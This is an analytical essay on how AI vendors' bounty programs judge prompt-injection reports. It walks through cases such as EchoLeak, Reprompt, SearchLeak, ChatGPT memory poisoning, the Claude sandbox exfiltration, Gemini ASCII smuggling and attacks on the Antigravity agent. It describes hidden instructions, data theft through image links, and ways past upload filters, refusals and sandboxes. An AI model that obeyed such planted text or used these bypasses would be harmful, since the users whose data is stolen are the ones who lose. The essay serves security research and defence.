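A finding that harms only the prompter can still count as a vulnerability. In the examples of the stranger's email, the link and the pasted text, the worker is both the prompter and the person who loses the mail. Microsoft's bounty terms don't exclude these cases, because their exclusion of self-jailbreaks refers to the attacker, not the prompter. The "own session" clause that Google published in 2023 came closer to excluding them, since a victim who clicks a stranger's link is also in their own session. But Google addressed that clause to researchers and applied it to bad content, so it doesn't cover stolen data.

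EchoLeak, an email attack on Microsoft's workplace assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows that the literal reading fails even when nobody clicks anything. An outsider sent an employee an email. Later the employee, who was the prompter, asked Copilot an ordinary work question. Copilot retrieved the email together with other material, and its answer carried private data to the outsider's server. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) reports that the attack could take anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history and whatever Copilot had fetched from the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal sites and Teams conversations.

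Security researchers call EchoLeak a "zero-click" attack because the employee did not have to open a link or respond to the outsider. The threat model in *EchoLeak* does assume that the employee uses Copilot at least occasionally. The outsider could not have been the prompter, because only authenticated users in the organization could query Copilot. That restriction also clearly settles the question about limits, since the outsider obtained the results of queries they had no right to make.

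Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", in which untrusted text makes a model use trusted data without the user's explicit consent. He compares it to a program with few privileges that reaches protected resources through a more privileged one, which is Hardy's confused deputy again. On this account, a reviewer should consider where the instruction came from and what data it affected, and disregard the fact that an employee's question triggered the violation.

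Microsoft gave EchoLeak the public identifier CVE-2025-32711 and rated it Critical, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*. INCIBE, the Spanish cybersecurity institute, lists its score as 9.3 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale for software flaws, in the database entry *CVE-2025-32711* (2025).

Microsoft took five months to fix the flaw. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reported that Microsoft attempted a fix in April 2025 and found further problems in May. Microsoft completed the fix on its own servers that month, so customers had nothing to install. Adir Gruss, a cofounder of Aim Security, whose researchers found the flaw, told Goldman that five months was on the "(very) high side". He said this was partly because the flaw was so new that it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and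 explain it to them. Microsoft said the attack had affected no customers.

### One click

Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) describes a flaw the security firm found in the consumer version of Copilot. In the attack, also called Reprompt, the victim only had to click a link to a genuine Microsoft address, which opened Copilot with the attacker's prompt already entered. Copilot then ran the prompt as if the victim had typed it and pressed Enter. The attacker could learn the victim's name and location, the files they had opened that day, their holiday plans and what they had discussed with Copilot before. The theft continued even if the victim closed the chat.

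A reviewer who saw only the conversation could easily mistake Reprompt for a self-jailbreak. The opening prompt came from the victim's account and session, and asked for the victim's own information. The link contained the evidence that someone else wrote the prompt, but it showed only part of the attack, because the attacker's server then supplied new instructions based on what Copilot had already sent. To answer the first of the five questions, a reviewer may therefore need to know how the prompt arrived as well as what it contained.

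Varonis calls Reprompt "fundamentally different" from EchoLeak because the user did not have to enter a prompt, though they did have to click a link. EchoLeak required no click, but the user had to ask Copilot a question. The number of clicks therefore seems a poor measure of the victim's part in an attack. An employee who uses Copilot every day will sooner or later ask a question that retrieves a hostile email, whereas a cautious person might never click the link. Clicks measure how easily a victim could have avoided the attack, but not whether the victim wanted it to happen.

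Varonis reported Reprompt to Microsoft in August 2025, and Microsoft patched it in January 2026, according to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*. Varonis does not mention a severity rating from Microsoft and says the flaw did not affect business customers using Microsoft 365 Copilot.

Five months later, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) showed that a similar link worked against those customers too. The link exploited a flaw in enterprise Copilot's search feature, which looks through a company's email, meetings and files. One click made Copilot search with all of the employee's permissions and send the results to the attacker. The attacker could obtain email, calendar details and any indexed files the employee could open, which might include salary information or acquisition plans. Security codes and password-reset links in the inbox were especially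 useful because they could get the attacker into the victim's other accounts. Varonis demonstrated the attack by extracting an email's subject line, which can itself contain a code.

Microsoft's official record of the flaw, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), describes it as letting "an unauthorized attacker" disclose information. In the coded summary that accompanies the score, Microsoft recorded that the attacker needed no privileges and that the attack required user interaction. The employee who clicked the link had signed in and was authorized to read the mail, so the unauthorized attacker can only have been the person who made the link. Microsoft correctly treated that person as the attacker, even though the prompt came from the employee's account.

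More surprisingly, Microsoft rated SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824) Critical, although its severity table for AI systems rates data theft that requires a click as Important. Microsoft describes the table as a guideline and also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit, so the rating doesn't strictly contradict it. But because Microsoft can rate an attack Critical even when it requires user interaction, EchoLeak's Critical rating alone can't establish whether an ordinary question to an assistant counts as interaction, though it would fit the view that it doesn't.

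The click lowered SearchLeak's CVSS score to 6.5, in the medium range. Under the CVSS formula, the same flaw would score 7.5 if it required no user interaction. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) attributed a score of 7.5 to the US National Vulnerability Database, but The Next Web found 6.5 in both that database and Microsoft's record. Despite the click, SearchLeak counted as a vulnerability under either score. Microsoft had fully mitigated the flaw by the time it published the record on June 4, 2026, and it recorded no exploitation.

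### Instructions that stay in memory

Many assistants save facts and preferences between conversations, and an outsider can try to add to them. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies were doing this with "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking one opens an assistant with a prompt that asks it to summarize the page and to remember the company as, for example, a trusted source. Over 60 days of reviewing links to AI assistants in email traffic, Microsoft's researchers found more than 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries. All 31 were real businesses, including health and finance services and one security vendor. Free tools for making the buttons were already available.

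These companies wanted to influence later answers, which they could do without extracting private data from the assistant. In Microsoft's invented example, a finance chief clicks a button on a blog post. Weeks later, the assistant recommends the blog's owner as a cloud supplier, and the finance chief's company signs a contract worth millions. The study is good evidence that businesses were trying this, but weaker evidence of harm, since Microsoft counted attempts and did not report how many succeeded. Success varied between assistants and over time, and Microsoft says that in multiple cases it could no longer reproduce behavior that people had reported earlier. Microsoft gave no severity rating, but it lists several protections in its own products, including filters for known injection patterns and controls that let users see and delete memories.

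In terms of the five questions, the company wrote the instruction, the reader submitted it, and the assistant used the reader's right to save memories. The reader lost impartial advice, which is a real loss but one that a researcher would struggle to demonstrate. The limit is also less obvious than with a mailbox, because readers may ask their assistants to remember anything they like. The company crossed a limit only if outsiders have no right to make that choice for readers.

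The vendors' rules could give three different results. If the only effect is a changed answer, Microsoft classifies it as a content issue. A researcher might argue that saving a memory on another user's behalf is a privileged action, which would make it at least Important, but Microsoft does not say whether it is. Google's category for lasting manipulation is the closest match, provided that one click does not count as "significant" interaction. OpenAI would want a leak of sensitive information or a harmful action by an agent, and a saved preference for one company's articles might be neither.

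These cases are easy to misjudge because the biased answer comes later than the attack. When the finance chief asks about suppliers, they write every prompt themselves, so a report describing only that conversation would look like a complaint about a biased answer. Someone can find the attack only by checking the stored memories and tracing the entry back to the button. The five questions therefore have to start with the earlier session, in which the assistant saved the instruction.

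### What the prompter knew

In Microsoft's demonstration, a reader could see the memory prompt in the link by holding the cursor over the button, and the prompt then appeared in the assistant's input field. Microsoft still treats the reader as the target of an attack. It defines memory poisoning as an outsider injecting "unauthorized instructions", and one of the methods it lists is tricking users into pasting a prompt. Microsoft's researchers thus recognize a victim when a user is tricked into pasting a prompt, even though the company's bounty terms might deny a reward to whoever reported it.

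Treating the author of an instruction as the attacker and the prompter as a possible victim works for EchoLeak, Reprompt, SearchLeak and the memory prompts, but it fails for ordinary jailbreaks because people share jailbreak prompts online. If the office worker copies one from a forum to get a page of abuse, the author and the prompter are different people, but nobody has attacked the worker, because the worker knew what the text was for and got what they wanted.

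The deciding fact is whether the prompter knew what the instruction would do and wanted it done. A reviewer can treat a stranger's jailbreak as a worker's own if the worker knowingly used it, but not if the worker submitted it by clicking on what looked like an article. A single prompt can contain both instructions the prompter wanted and instructions they didn't know about, and a reviewer should judge these separately. For example, the reader who clicked "Summarize with AI" wanted the summary but didn't know about the memory instruction.

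What a user knew is difficult to establish after a real incident. An employee trying to leak confidential files could paste a prompt into the assistant and later blame a stranger for it. Reviewers of bounty reports have an easier task because the researcher usually demonstrates the attack on a test account, with no real victim. They can ask what an ordinary user would have noticed. If the pasted text plainly told the assistant to forward the whole inbox to an unknown address, a vendor could reasonably compare it to self-XSS and reject the report. If the same instruction were buried in a long and otherwise useful prompt, the victim would be much more like the employees who clicked the SearchLeak link.

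## Do decisions on real reports follow the written rules?

In cases researchers have made public, vendors usually accept a report that shows a stranger stealing a user's data and reject one in which the researcher affected only their own session. Most of the difficult reports are those in which a stranger changes what an assistant remembers or tells its user but steals no data.

A refusal that looks wrong can have three explanations. The reviewer may have misapplied the rule, the report may not yet have shown harm to anyone, or the rule may be too unclear to decide the case. To tell these apart, one has to compare the refusal with what the researcher had demonstrated by then and with the rules in force at the time. Five disputes left enough of a public record to attempt this:

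| Date | What the researcher showed | Who could lose something | Vendor's first answer | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | A website plants false memories in OpenAI's ChatGPT | The user who has ChatGPT read the site | Closed it as a model safety issue | After a second report, OpenAI blocked a way of stealing data |
| December 2024 | A blog comment plants and steals ChatGPT memories, and a link gets past ChatGPT's check on web addresses | The user who asks for a summary | No decision | None before the finder published |
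| September 2025 | Invisible text changes what Google's Gemini tells people about their calendar | The person invited to a meeting | Declined to act | None known |
| October 2025 | A document makes Anthropic's Claude upload a user's data to an attacker | The user who asks for a summary | Closed it as out of scope | Anthropic accepted it five days later |
| January 2026 | Microsoft's Copilot reveals its system prompt, takes in a forbidden type of file and runs commands in its sandbox | Apparently nobody | Denied that these were vulnerabilities | None known |

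### Refusals that fit the rule

Microsoft's refusal is the easiest to reconcile with its rules. In early January 2026, the security engineer John Russell published four findings about Copilot. According to TecnetOne's *Copilot and Prompt Injection*, Russell used direct and indirect prompt injection to expose Copilot's system prompt, bypassed its file upload restrictions, and ran commands in its isolated Linux environment. Microsoft closed the cases, saying they "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities" (quoted in HackingPassion's *Microsoft Patches Copilot Vulnerability That Leaked Data with One Click*, 2026).

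Microsoft gave three reasons: Russell had not crossed a defined security boundary, the effects stayed in the user's own session, and nobody had gained unauthorized data or higher privileges. These reasons cover both parts of the test, the victim and the trust boundary.

None of the four findings, as TecnetOne describes them, harmed another user. Microsoft does not count extracting a system prompt as a vulnerability, so it doesn't matter who wrote the instruction that extracted it. Commands run in a sandbox endanger other people only if they escape it or reach another customer's files. The indirect injection comes closest to having a victim, because a stranger who can make Copilot print its system prompt might also be able to make it send out someone's mail, though Russell does not seem to have demonstrated that.

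The bypass of the upload restriction is harder to dismiss. Copilot blocks uploads of some file types. Russell converted a blocked file into base64, a standard way of writing any file as plain text, then uploaded the text and reconstructed the file inside the session. This bypassed a limit Microsoft had set, so it arguably meets the boundary condition. Microsoft could answer that the filter is only a defense-in-depth feature, like the consent prompt in Windows. Its classification for AI systems doesn't settle the question because it lists types of flaw but, unlike the Windows criteria, doesn't list which boundaries count.

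Microsoft had treated an earlier sandbox finding differently. In April 2025, the Dutch company Eye Security found a way to run commands with system-level access in the Python sandbox of Copilot's enterprise version. Microsoft fixed the flaw and rated it medium severity but paid no bounty, according to Windows Report's *Security Flaw in Microsoft Copilot Enterprise Let Attackers Run Code, Now Patched* (2025). The two decisions are consistent if Eye Security gained privileges that the sandbox should have withheld and Russell used only those that every user gets. TecnetOne describes Russell's commands too briefly to confirm this.

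Russell objected that Claude had refused the same inputs. His objection is a good argument that Microsoft could have blocked the inputs, but a weak argument that they were vulnerabilities, because the test concerns harm and access. Microsoft tries to prevent some things that it won't call vulnerabilities. In Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger describes how he once extracted Copilot's system prompt by asking for it in German. When he tried again in 2026, Microsoft had blocked the trick.

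Microsoft has accepted several reports in which a stranger could steal a user's data, including EchoLeak, which it rated Critical. The Cloud Security Alliance published researchers' account of a zero-click data theft from an agent they had built on Copilot Studio, Microsoft's platform for custom assistants. Microsoft also rated that flaw Critical and fixed it within two months, but the researchers' tests suggested that the fix was mainly a filter to block their particular prompts. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* describes CoSnitch, an attack in which Varonis combined malicious links with planted memories to get data out of Copilot. Microsoft patched it in 2026.

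### A mistake that Anthropic admitted

Anthropic at first rejected a report of data theft that Rehberger submitted on October 25, 2025, closing it within an hour. According to Rehberger's account in Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, Anthropic called the finding "explicitly out of scope" and classified it as a model safety issue.

Claude can run code in a sandbox, and Anthropic had recently allowed that code to make network requests. By default the code could contact only a short list of approved addresses, mostly services for installing software but also Anthropic's API. Rehberger hid instructions in a document and, playing the victim, asked Claude to summarize it. Claude saved the victim's most recent conversation as a file and uploaded it to Anthropic's storage with the attacker's access key, so the file ended up in the attacker's account. An attacker could take up to 30 megabytes at a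 time this way.

The attack worked on the first try, but Claude then refused it repeatedly, apparently because an access key in the hidden text looked suspicious. Rehberger got past the refusals by mixing in a lot of harmless code, such as lines that print "Hello, world".

The network restriction controlled which address the data went to but not whose account received it. The victim lost a private conversation and the attacker got data they had no right to, so the report met both conditions of the test. Rehberger suggested that Anthropic restrict the sandbox to the logged-in user's account.

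On October 30, Anthropic confirmed that data theft of this kind was in scope and that it should not have closed the report. Rehberger attributes the error to a "process hiccup". This is the clearest example of a misapplied rule, because Anthropic conceded the mistake and Rehberger mentions no new evidence from the five days in between.

It is less clear why the reviewer got it wrong. The reviewer may have recognized a prompt injection and classed it with jailbreaks as a model behavior issue, without considering what the injection achieved. Anthropic's documentation is consistent with this explanation. There, Anthropic warned that someone could trick Claude into sending data to third parties, advised users to watch Claude and stop it if necessary, and invited them to report problems with the thumbs-down button. Some vendors refuse reports because a product is working as designed. Anthropic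 could have tried to defend its decision on that basis but didn't.

Anthropic accepted Rehberger's report, but according to *Microsoft hedges AI bet with Claude integration but security doubts linger* (2026), the company still had not fixed the flaw when it launched Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, three months after the report. A later demonstration of the attack extracted financial documents containing partial Social Security numbers.

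### A theft that came in the second report

OpenAI had also closed one of Rehberger's reports as a model safety issue, but that report had shown less. In May 2024, Rehberger told OpenAI that text on a web page could make ChatGPT save false memories when a user asked it to read the page. He was then concerned with misinformation, scams and other answers that an attacker could control, according to Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*.

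In June, Rehberger sent OpenAI a second report that demonstrated data theft. The planted memory now made ChatGPT include an image, which could be invisible, in every answer. The image's web address sent the user's messages and ChatGPT's replies to the attacker's server, in that conversation and every later one. OpenAI fixed the flaw in the ChatGPT app for macOS that September.

After the second report, OpenAI fixed only the theft, and a website could still plant memories. Rehberger had reported theft through images as early as April 2023, and OpenAI had responded that December with url_safe, a check on whether ChatGPT may safely display a link or image. The check covered only the web version, so the phone and macOS apps remained exposed. The September fix therefore seems to have dealt with a kind of theft that OpenAI already considered worth preventing, which makes it weak evidence that the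 second report changed OpenAI's mind by supplying the missing victim.

On this evidence, OpenAI never reversed its first decision. It treated the theft as a security flaw and kept classifying the planted memory as a model safety issue. But it may have had no reliable way to stop memories from being planted, in which case the limited fix is weaker evidence of how it classified the problem.

Whether the first decision followed OpenAI's rules depends on what "security impact" means. Under OpenAI's 2023 scope text, a problem with a model's output could count only if it had such an impact. A website that writes lasting entries in a stranger's account has changed data without permission, which security engineers ordinarily call a breach of integrity. On that reading, OpenAI should have accepted the May report. A reviewer could equally have seen only false statements in a chat, which OpenAI excluded.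 The refusal could reflect either missing evidence of harm or an unclear rule. Microsoft's acceptance of CoSnitch doesn't show how vendors treat planted memories on their own, because Varonis had also shown data theft.

### Reports without a ruling

In December 2024 the security firm Tenable reported another attack on ChatGPT's memory, and this time the first report included theft. According to Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT*, ChatGPT used a second model, SearchGPT, to search the web and read pages. SearchGPT had no access to the user's memories, presumably to keep hostile pages away from them. Tenable got around this separation with text that made SearchGPT print instructions for ChatGPT, which then followed them. An attacker could leave such text in the comments under a news story or blog post. If a reader asked ChatGPT to summarize the page, the attacker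 could plant new memories and steal existing ones.

The report should have qualified under OpenAI's scope text, since the attack had a victim and gave a stranger access to private data, but Tenable had trouble getting anyone to consider it. When Tenable asked for a security contact on December 23, an automatic reply directed it to Bugcrowd, the company that runs OpenAI's bounty platform. A week later Tenable explained that it could not use Bugcrowd, and OpenAI replied that the bounty program was "the only way for us to assist you". A staff member then confirmed that Tenable had been writing to the right address, and Tenable sent the full report the same day. It asked for an update six times between January 12 and March 16, 2025, recorded no answer, and published its advisory while the flaw was still unfixed.

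Tenable also found a way past url_safe, which it describes in *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass*. The check always approved addresses at bing.com. Bing gives each site it indexes bing.com links that redirect to that site, so an attacker with an indexed site could get ChatGPT to load an image from it. OpenAI acknowledged the report on December 10, 2024, the day Tenable sent it. Tenable asked for updates six times, then again published without a fix.

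It is less obvious that the url_safe report should have counted. Bypassing the check harms nobody until an attacker combines it with an injection, much as bypassing a defense-in-depth feature in Windows does no harm by itself. OpenAI may also have known of the weakness already, since Rehberger had described some ways around url_safe when OpenAI introduced it and published more while Tenable was waiting.

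Neither case shows how OpenAI applied its rule, because OpenAI did not announce a decision. Tenable's timelines record only what the two companies told each other, and OpenAI's engineers may have been working on the flaws without mentioning it. For the researcher, though, months of silence are much like a refusal.

### When only the answer changes

On September 18, 2025, the security firm FireTail reported to Google that Gemini followed instructions in text its users could not see, according to Cyber Security News. The technique, ASCII smuggling, uses special characters that most programs do not display. Gemini passed these characters to the model with the rest of the input. In one example, the visible prompt asked for five random words, but hidden characters made Gemini print "FireTail" instead.

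The researcher who found the flaw, Viktor Markopoulos, also tested it on other people's calendars. *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, by vict0ni, explains that a stranger could send an invitation with the visible title "Meeting." and hidden text that made Gemini describe the meeting as optional. Hidden text could also replace the description, the link and the organizer's name. One test invitation named Barack Obama as the organizer. Gemini could read an invitation even if the recipient hadn't accepted it.

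Google decided not to act on the ASCII smuggling attack in Gemini. BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* quotes Google telling FireTail that the attack "can only result in social engineering" (deceiving a person rather than breaking into a system) and that a fix "would not make our users less prone to such attacks". FireTail's chief executive, Jeremy Snider, disagreed, arguing that users are safer with fewer openings for social engineering. Infopackets' *Google Dismisses 'ASCII Smuggling' Attack in Gemini* reports that FireTail found ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude blocked the attack by cleaning their input, while DeepSeek and Grok were as vulnerable as Gemini.

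Google's argument against self-XSS did not apply here because other vendors had shown that an application can prevent the attack. Google seems to have meant that attackers could deceive the same people another way, such as by putting a visible lie in the invitation. I find no support for that in the calendar test, where the invitation looked normal and the false details came from an assistant the recipient had reason to trust.

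 A visible lie at least gives the recipient something to check.

Google's 2023 criteria still applied that September, and they could support either accepting or refusing the report. The hidden text had not changed the victim's account or assets. It had only made Gemini misreport an invitation that anyone was free to send. But a worker who skips a meeting because Gemini called it optional has arguably made the kind of decision the criteria also protected. The "own session" exclusion doesn't apply, since the person deceived was not the researcher. The refusal therefore looks more like the result of an unclear rule than a mistake in applying it.

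Missing evidence may have contributed to Google's decision not to fix the Gemini flaw. FireTail warned that hidden commands in an email could make Gemini search a connected inbox for sensitive information, and Android Authority's *Google says it won't fix Gemini security flaw* (2025) led with the risk of a stranger obtaining the user's data. The tests that Markopoulos describes changed what Gemini told its user but did not take anything from the user's account. Google would have found it much harder to classify a demonstration of stolen mail as social engineering. It was already trying to prevent such theft. Tenable's *The Trifecta* reports that Gemini had stopped displaying the kind of image that carries data to an attacker's server.

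Google's phishing rules leave a similar gap. In July 2025, Mozilla's bug-hunting group 0din showed that hidden text in an email could make Gemini's summary falsely warn readers that their accounts had been compromised, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation reveals Google Gemini for Workspace flaw*. Google opened an AI bounty program that October, but its phishing category is about planted web code. A false warning in a Gemini summary doesn't clearly qualify, even though it could deceive the same reader.

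In 2026, Microsoft worked on a fix for a comparable attack found by Håkon Måløy, in which hidden instructions in a Word document could make Microsoft 365 Copilot alter the figures in a report. Copilot also copied the instructions into the finished file, which could then infect the next document. Måløy writes in *Context Collapse, Part 3* (En Klype Salt, 2026) that Microsoft had 144 days to respond before publication, after two extensions of the original 90-day period. Microsoft made two fixes, but neither closed the underlying flaw, according to Constantin's *Microsoft Copilot's 'Word worm' still works 144 days after disclosure* (2026).

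Microsoft's response to Måløy's attack doesn't necessarily show that Microsoft takes altered output more seriously than Google does, because the two cases differ. Måløy's attack didn't need to steal anything to do damage. It made Copilot change a file and spread the attacker's instructions, while Gemini gave a false answer. Google's 2023 criteria might well have covered Måløy's attack too, because it altered a victim's data.

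### Why these disputes give no error rate

Published disputes are a biased sample, so we cannot use them to calculate how often vendors decide wrongly. Researchers have more reason to publicize a refusal they consider unfair or an attack they consider impressive than a weak report that a vendor rightly refused. Without knowing how many reports vendors received and decided, we also cannot tell whether five disputes are a large or tiny share of the difficult cases.

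The bias can also make vendors look better than they are. Researchers name their most striking attacks, and journalists cover them. *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported ReLeak, a set of three similar zero-click methods against Copilot, on December 5, 2026, after EchoLeak, Reprompt, SearchLeak and CoSnitch. Attacks like these are the easiest for a reviewer to recognize as vulnerabilities. If a vendor wrongly rejects a report and the researcher gives up, there may be no public record of it.

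Publicity can also change the outcome. Rehberger added Anthropic's correction to *Claude Pirate* as an update, which suggests that the post was already public when Anthropic reconsidered. The same report from someone without a well-read blog might have stayed closed. Two of the five disputes involved Rehberger, so the five are not independent evidence of how vendors behave. Most of what is known about the vendors' replies comes from the researchers who disagreed with them.

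Outsiders would need a random sample of all the AI reports a vendor received, including those it accepted, to estimate the vendor's error rate. Several reviewers could then apply the rules in force at the time without knowing what the vendor decided. If the reviewers agreed with one another but not with the vendor, the vendor probably misapplied its rule. If they couldn't agree about a case like FireTail's, the problem would more likely be the rule.

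## Who decides what counts as a trust boundary?

For most AI products, the vendor decides, because whether a finding meets the boundary condition depends on which limits the vendor has promised to enforce. Microsoft lists those limits in advance for Windows, but vendors of AI agents more often describe theirs in product documentation, lists of known problems, or replies to researchers who have reported a flaw.

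### Enforced controls and best-effort safeguards

An *enforced control* is a limit that ordinary software applies regardless of the model's output, such as a login, a file permission or a sandbox. A *best-effort safeguard*, such as a model refusal, a content filter or a warning to users, only makes a bad result less likely. Vendors usually treat these safeguards much as Microsoft treats defense-in-depth features in Windows.

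This distinction can decide the payroll case. Suppose the company has restricted the folder with a file permission, and the worker's prompt gets the assistant to open it anyway. The worker has bypassed an enforced control, so there is a security flaw to fix. Now suppose the assistant's account can open the folder, and the company has only instructed the assistant not to. The worker sees the same salary, but the vendor can reply that instructions to a model are best-effort and that the company should have set a permission.

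Refusals are just as unreliable when a model can take actions. In November 2025, Rehberger tested a coding agent that would open a calculator, the usual harmless demonstration, but often refused to download and run a script from a stranger's server. A few tricks got past these refusals. Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* calls them "suggestions, and not a security boundary".

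By contrast, the sandbox described in Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* uses the operating system to restrict what an agent's commands can access, so the restriction holds even if an attacker has completely fooled the model. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that a sandbox must restrict both files and network connections. An agent with open network access could send out any secret it can read, and one with open file access could break out of the sandbox and then reach the network. A sandbox's settings determine what it restricts, and Microsoft warns that data can still leave through network connections the user has permitted or through tools that run outside the sandbox.

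Approval prompts are harder to classify. Software enforces the pause before an action, but the protection depends on someone reading the prompt. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. In a study Anthropic paid for, one prompt per session contained a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 of 1,053 testers (13.6%) blocked it. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, but the result is still poor for a control that relies entirely on the user's attention.

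Claude Code's auto mode replaces most of these prompts with a classifier that blocks actions it flags as dangerous. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. But when Rehberger reported a way around it in 2026, Anthropic described auto mode as a convenience, not a security guarantee, according to his paraphrase in The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*.

Whether a protection counts as a trust boundary therefore depends on what the vendor has promised, and is weak evidence of how well the protection works. A sandbox with a serious bug is still a boundary, and a safeguard that works much better than a human reviewer may not be one.

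### Google's list of known issues

Google released Antigravity, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, on November 18, 2025. The agent can read and change a developer's files, run commands and browse the web. Within a week, several researchers had shown that a stranger could use text to make the agent use these abilities against the developer.

PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* describes one such attack. A developer asks the agent to follow an online guide to some Oracle software. A passage in one-point type, too small to notice, instructs the agent to collect code and login credentials and open a web address that contains them. By default, Antigravity blocks the agent from reading files listed in .gitignore, which names files to keep out of shared code and often includes the one holding credentials. The agent got around this block by printing the file with a terminal command.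 Antigravity also restricted the agent's browser to approved sites, but Google's default list included a site where anyone can set up an address and record every request to it.

PromptArmor did not report the attack, because Google had already indicated that it knew of the risk. Another researcher, P1njc70r, had reported data theft through images, the same method as in SpAIware. Willison (2025), in *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data*, quotes P1njc70r as saying that Google "flagged my report as intended behavior".

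That description was odd, because Google wanted to fix the problem. After the first reports, Google began publishing a list of known issues in Antigravity, which included data theft and running an attacker's commands through injected instructions. According to Willison, Google was working on fixes for both but would not pay bounties for reports of them.

Google's reply to the security firm Mindgard suggests how the two positions fit together. In the reply, which Mindgard's *Forced Descent* (2025) reproduces, Google closed a report as "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)" but explained that "we already know about this issue". Google's bounty rules had long excluded issues the company already knew about. The status therefore seems to have covered both products that behave as designed, which the vendor plans to leave alone, and known problems, which the vendor may agree are flaws while declining to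 pay for another report of them.

The list of known issues also shows where Google drew its boundary. On data theft, Google wrote that the agent is cautious with sensitive files but "there's no enforcement". On running commands, Google limited the known issue to settings that let the agent decide when to ask the developer, or let it run nearly everything. If the developer has turned automatic execution off, Google asks people to "please file a report". Google thus treated the agent's caution as a best-effort safeguard and the "Off" setting as a limit it meant to enforce.

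Under the test, PromptArmor's attack doesn't have to break a promised limit to count as a vulnerability. It meets the victim condition because the developer loses credentials to a stranger. Another report of the same theft earns nothing because of Google's list, but the list is no reason to doubt that the theft is a vulnerability.

### A report that Google closed and reopened

Mindgard's finding was a harder case for the list. A coding project can carry its own rules for the agent, and Antigravity's system prompt required the agent to follow them without exception. Mindgard wrote a rule that made the agent copy a file from the project into Antigravity's global settings folder. From then on, Antigravity ran the attacker's command every time it started, even after the developer removed and reinstalled the program. The attack only required the developer to open the project, mark it as trusted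 and type "hi".

Google closed the report on November 21, two days after receiving it, but reopened it the same day when Mindgard objected that its finding was not on the list. The objection seems right. The attack worked with automatic execution off, the condition under which Google had asked for reports. It also wrote outside the project folder, which Antigravity's default settings are supposed to prevent. Mindgard also argued that this was not a prompt injection because Antigravity treats project rules as trusted. That matters less, because the developer was a victim either way: a stranger wrote the rule, and the developer did not know what it would do.

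On November 25, Google's bounty team passed the report to the product team, which would decide whether to fix the flaw. The bounty team initially judged it "not severe enough to qualify for a reward", but a panel still had to review it.

### The secure mode that earned a reward

Pillar Security's report went better. Google designed Secure Mode, Antigravity's strictest setting, to restrict network access, prevent the agent from writing outside the project and run all commands in a sandbox. *Prompt Injection leads to RCE and Sandbox Escape in Antigravity* (Lisichkin, 2026) explains how the firm got past it. Antigravity's built-in file search tool passes the search text to another program without checking it, and that program can read certain text as an option to run files. Secure Mode didn't examine the search because it checked only terminal commands, not built-in tools. An attacker could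 have the agent create a file of commands and then run it through a search.

Pillar Security reported the flaw on January 7, 2026. Google accepted the report on January 24, marked the flaw as fixed on February 28 and awarded a bounty on March 26.

The documented promise is a good explanation for Google's decision to accept this report. Pillar Security's first demonstration used direct prompt injection, in which a user made their own editor open a calculator on their own computer. That would look much like a self-jailbreak, except that it also showed Secure Mode failing to do what Google had said it would. But the same flaw worked when the instructions were in a file from a public code repository, and Google's reviewers may have been thinking of users who could be attacked that way.

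Either of two other explanations could plausibly account for the patch and the reward without Secure Mode. The flaw may have qualified because it was new. Google had not listed it, and a bounty program that pays only for first reports would have rejected P1njc70r's report of the theft whatever Google had promised. Google may also have acted because the flaw was easy to fix. Programmers have known for decades how to stop a program from mistaking search text for an option, but nobody knows how to make a model reliably ignore a stranger's instructions.

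A second report about Secure Mode, *XSS in Firebase Studio (Awarded $7500, Deprecated)* (NDevTK, 2026), describes how the agent could edit a settings file inside the project so that the editor ran a command the next time it started. NDevTK based the argument on Google's documentation, quoting its invitation to report problems when automatic execution is off. The page lists awards for other findings but none for this one.

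| Report | Protection the attack got past | Google's response |
|---|---|---|
| P1njc70r, November 2025 | The agent's own caution | "Intended behavior" |
| Mindgard, November 2025 | The "Off" setting for automatic commands, and the limit on writing outside the project | Closed, reopened the same day and passed to the product team, with a reward unlikely |
| Pillar Security, January 2026 | Secure Mode | Fixed in February and rewarded in March |
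| NDevTK, published March 2026 | Secure Mode | No award recorded |

NDevTK's report may have received no award because it duplicated someone else's, so the missing award doesn't mean that Google dismissed it. According to a forum reply to Erick_Joseph in *Ah, did you change how the AI responds to security verifications?*, Google changed Antigravity in June 2026 so that in strict mode the agent must ask before touching the folder NDevTK had used. Together, the four reports suggest that a broken promise helps get a finding accepted but doesn't guarantee payment.

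### Can a vendor define a flaw away?

Critics object that a vendor that decides which limits count as trust boundaries can exclude any problem it would rather not fix. Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* (2026) describes vendors whose strict definition of a vulnerability left out prompt injection, user error and problems in browser security. Real attacks often combine several of these, so each company involved can point to a part it isn't responsible for. The article calls for an explicit division of responsibility between vendors and customers, like the one that developed when businesses moved to the cloud.

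Mindgard objects to a specific change that Google made to the list of known issues on November 25, while Mindgard's report was still open. The description of data theft had covered theft through formatted text that the editor displays. Google widened it to cover theft through "multiple vectors", including the agent's tools, "or by other means", and did not tell Mindgard.

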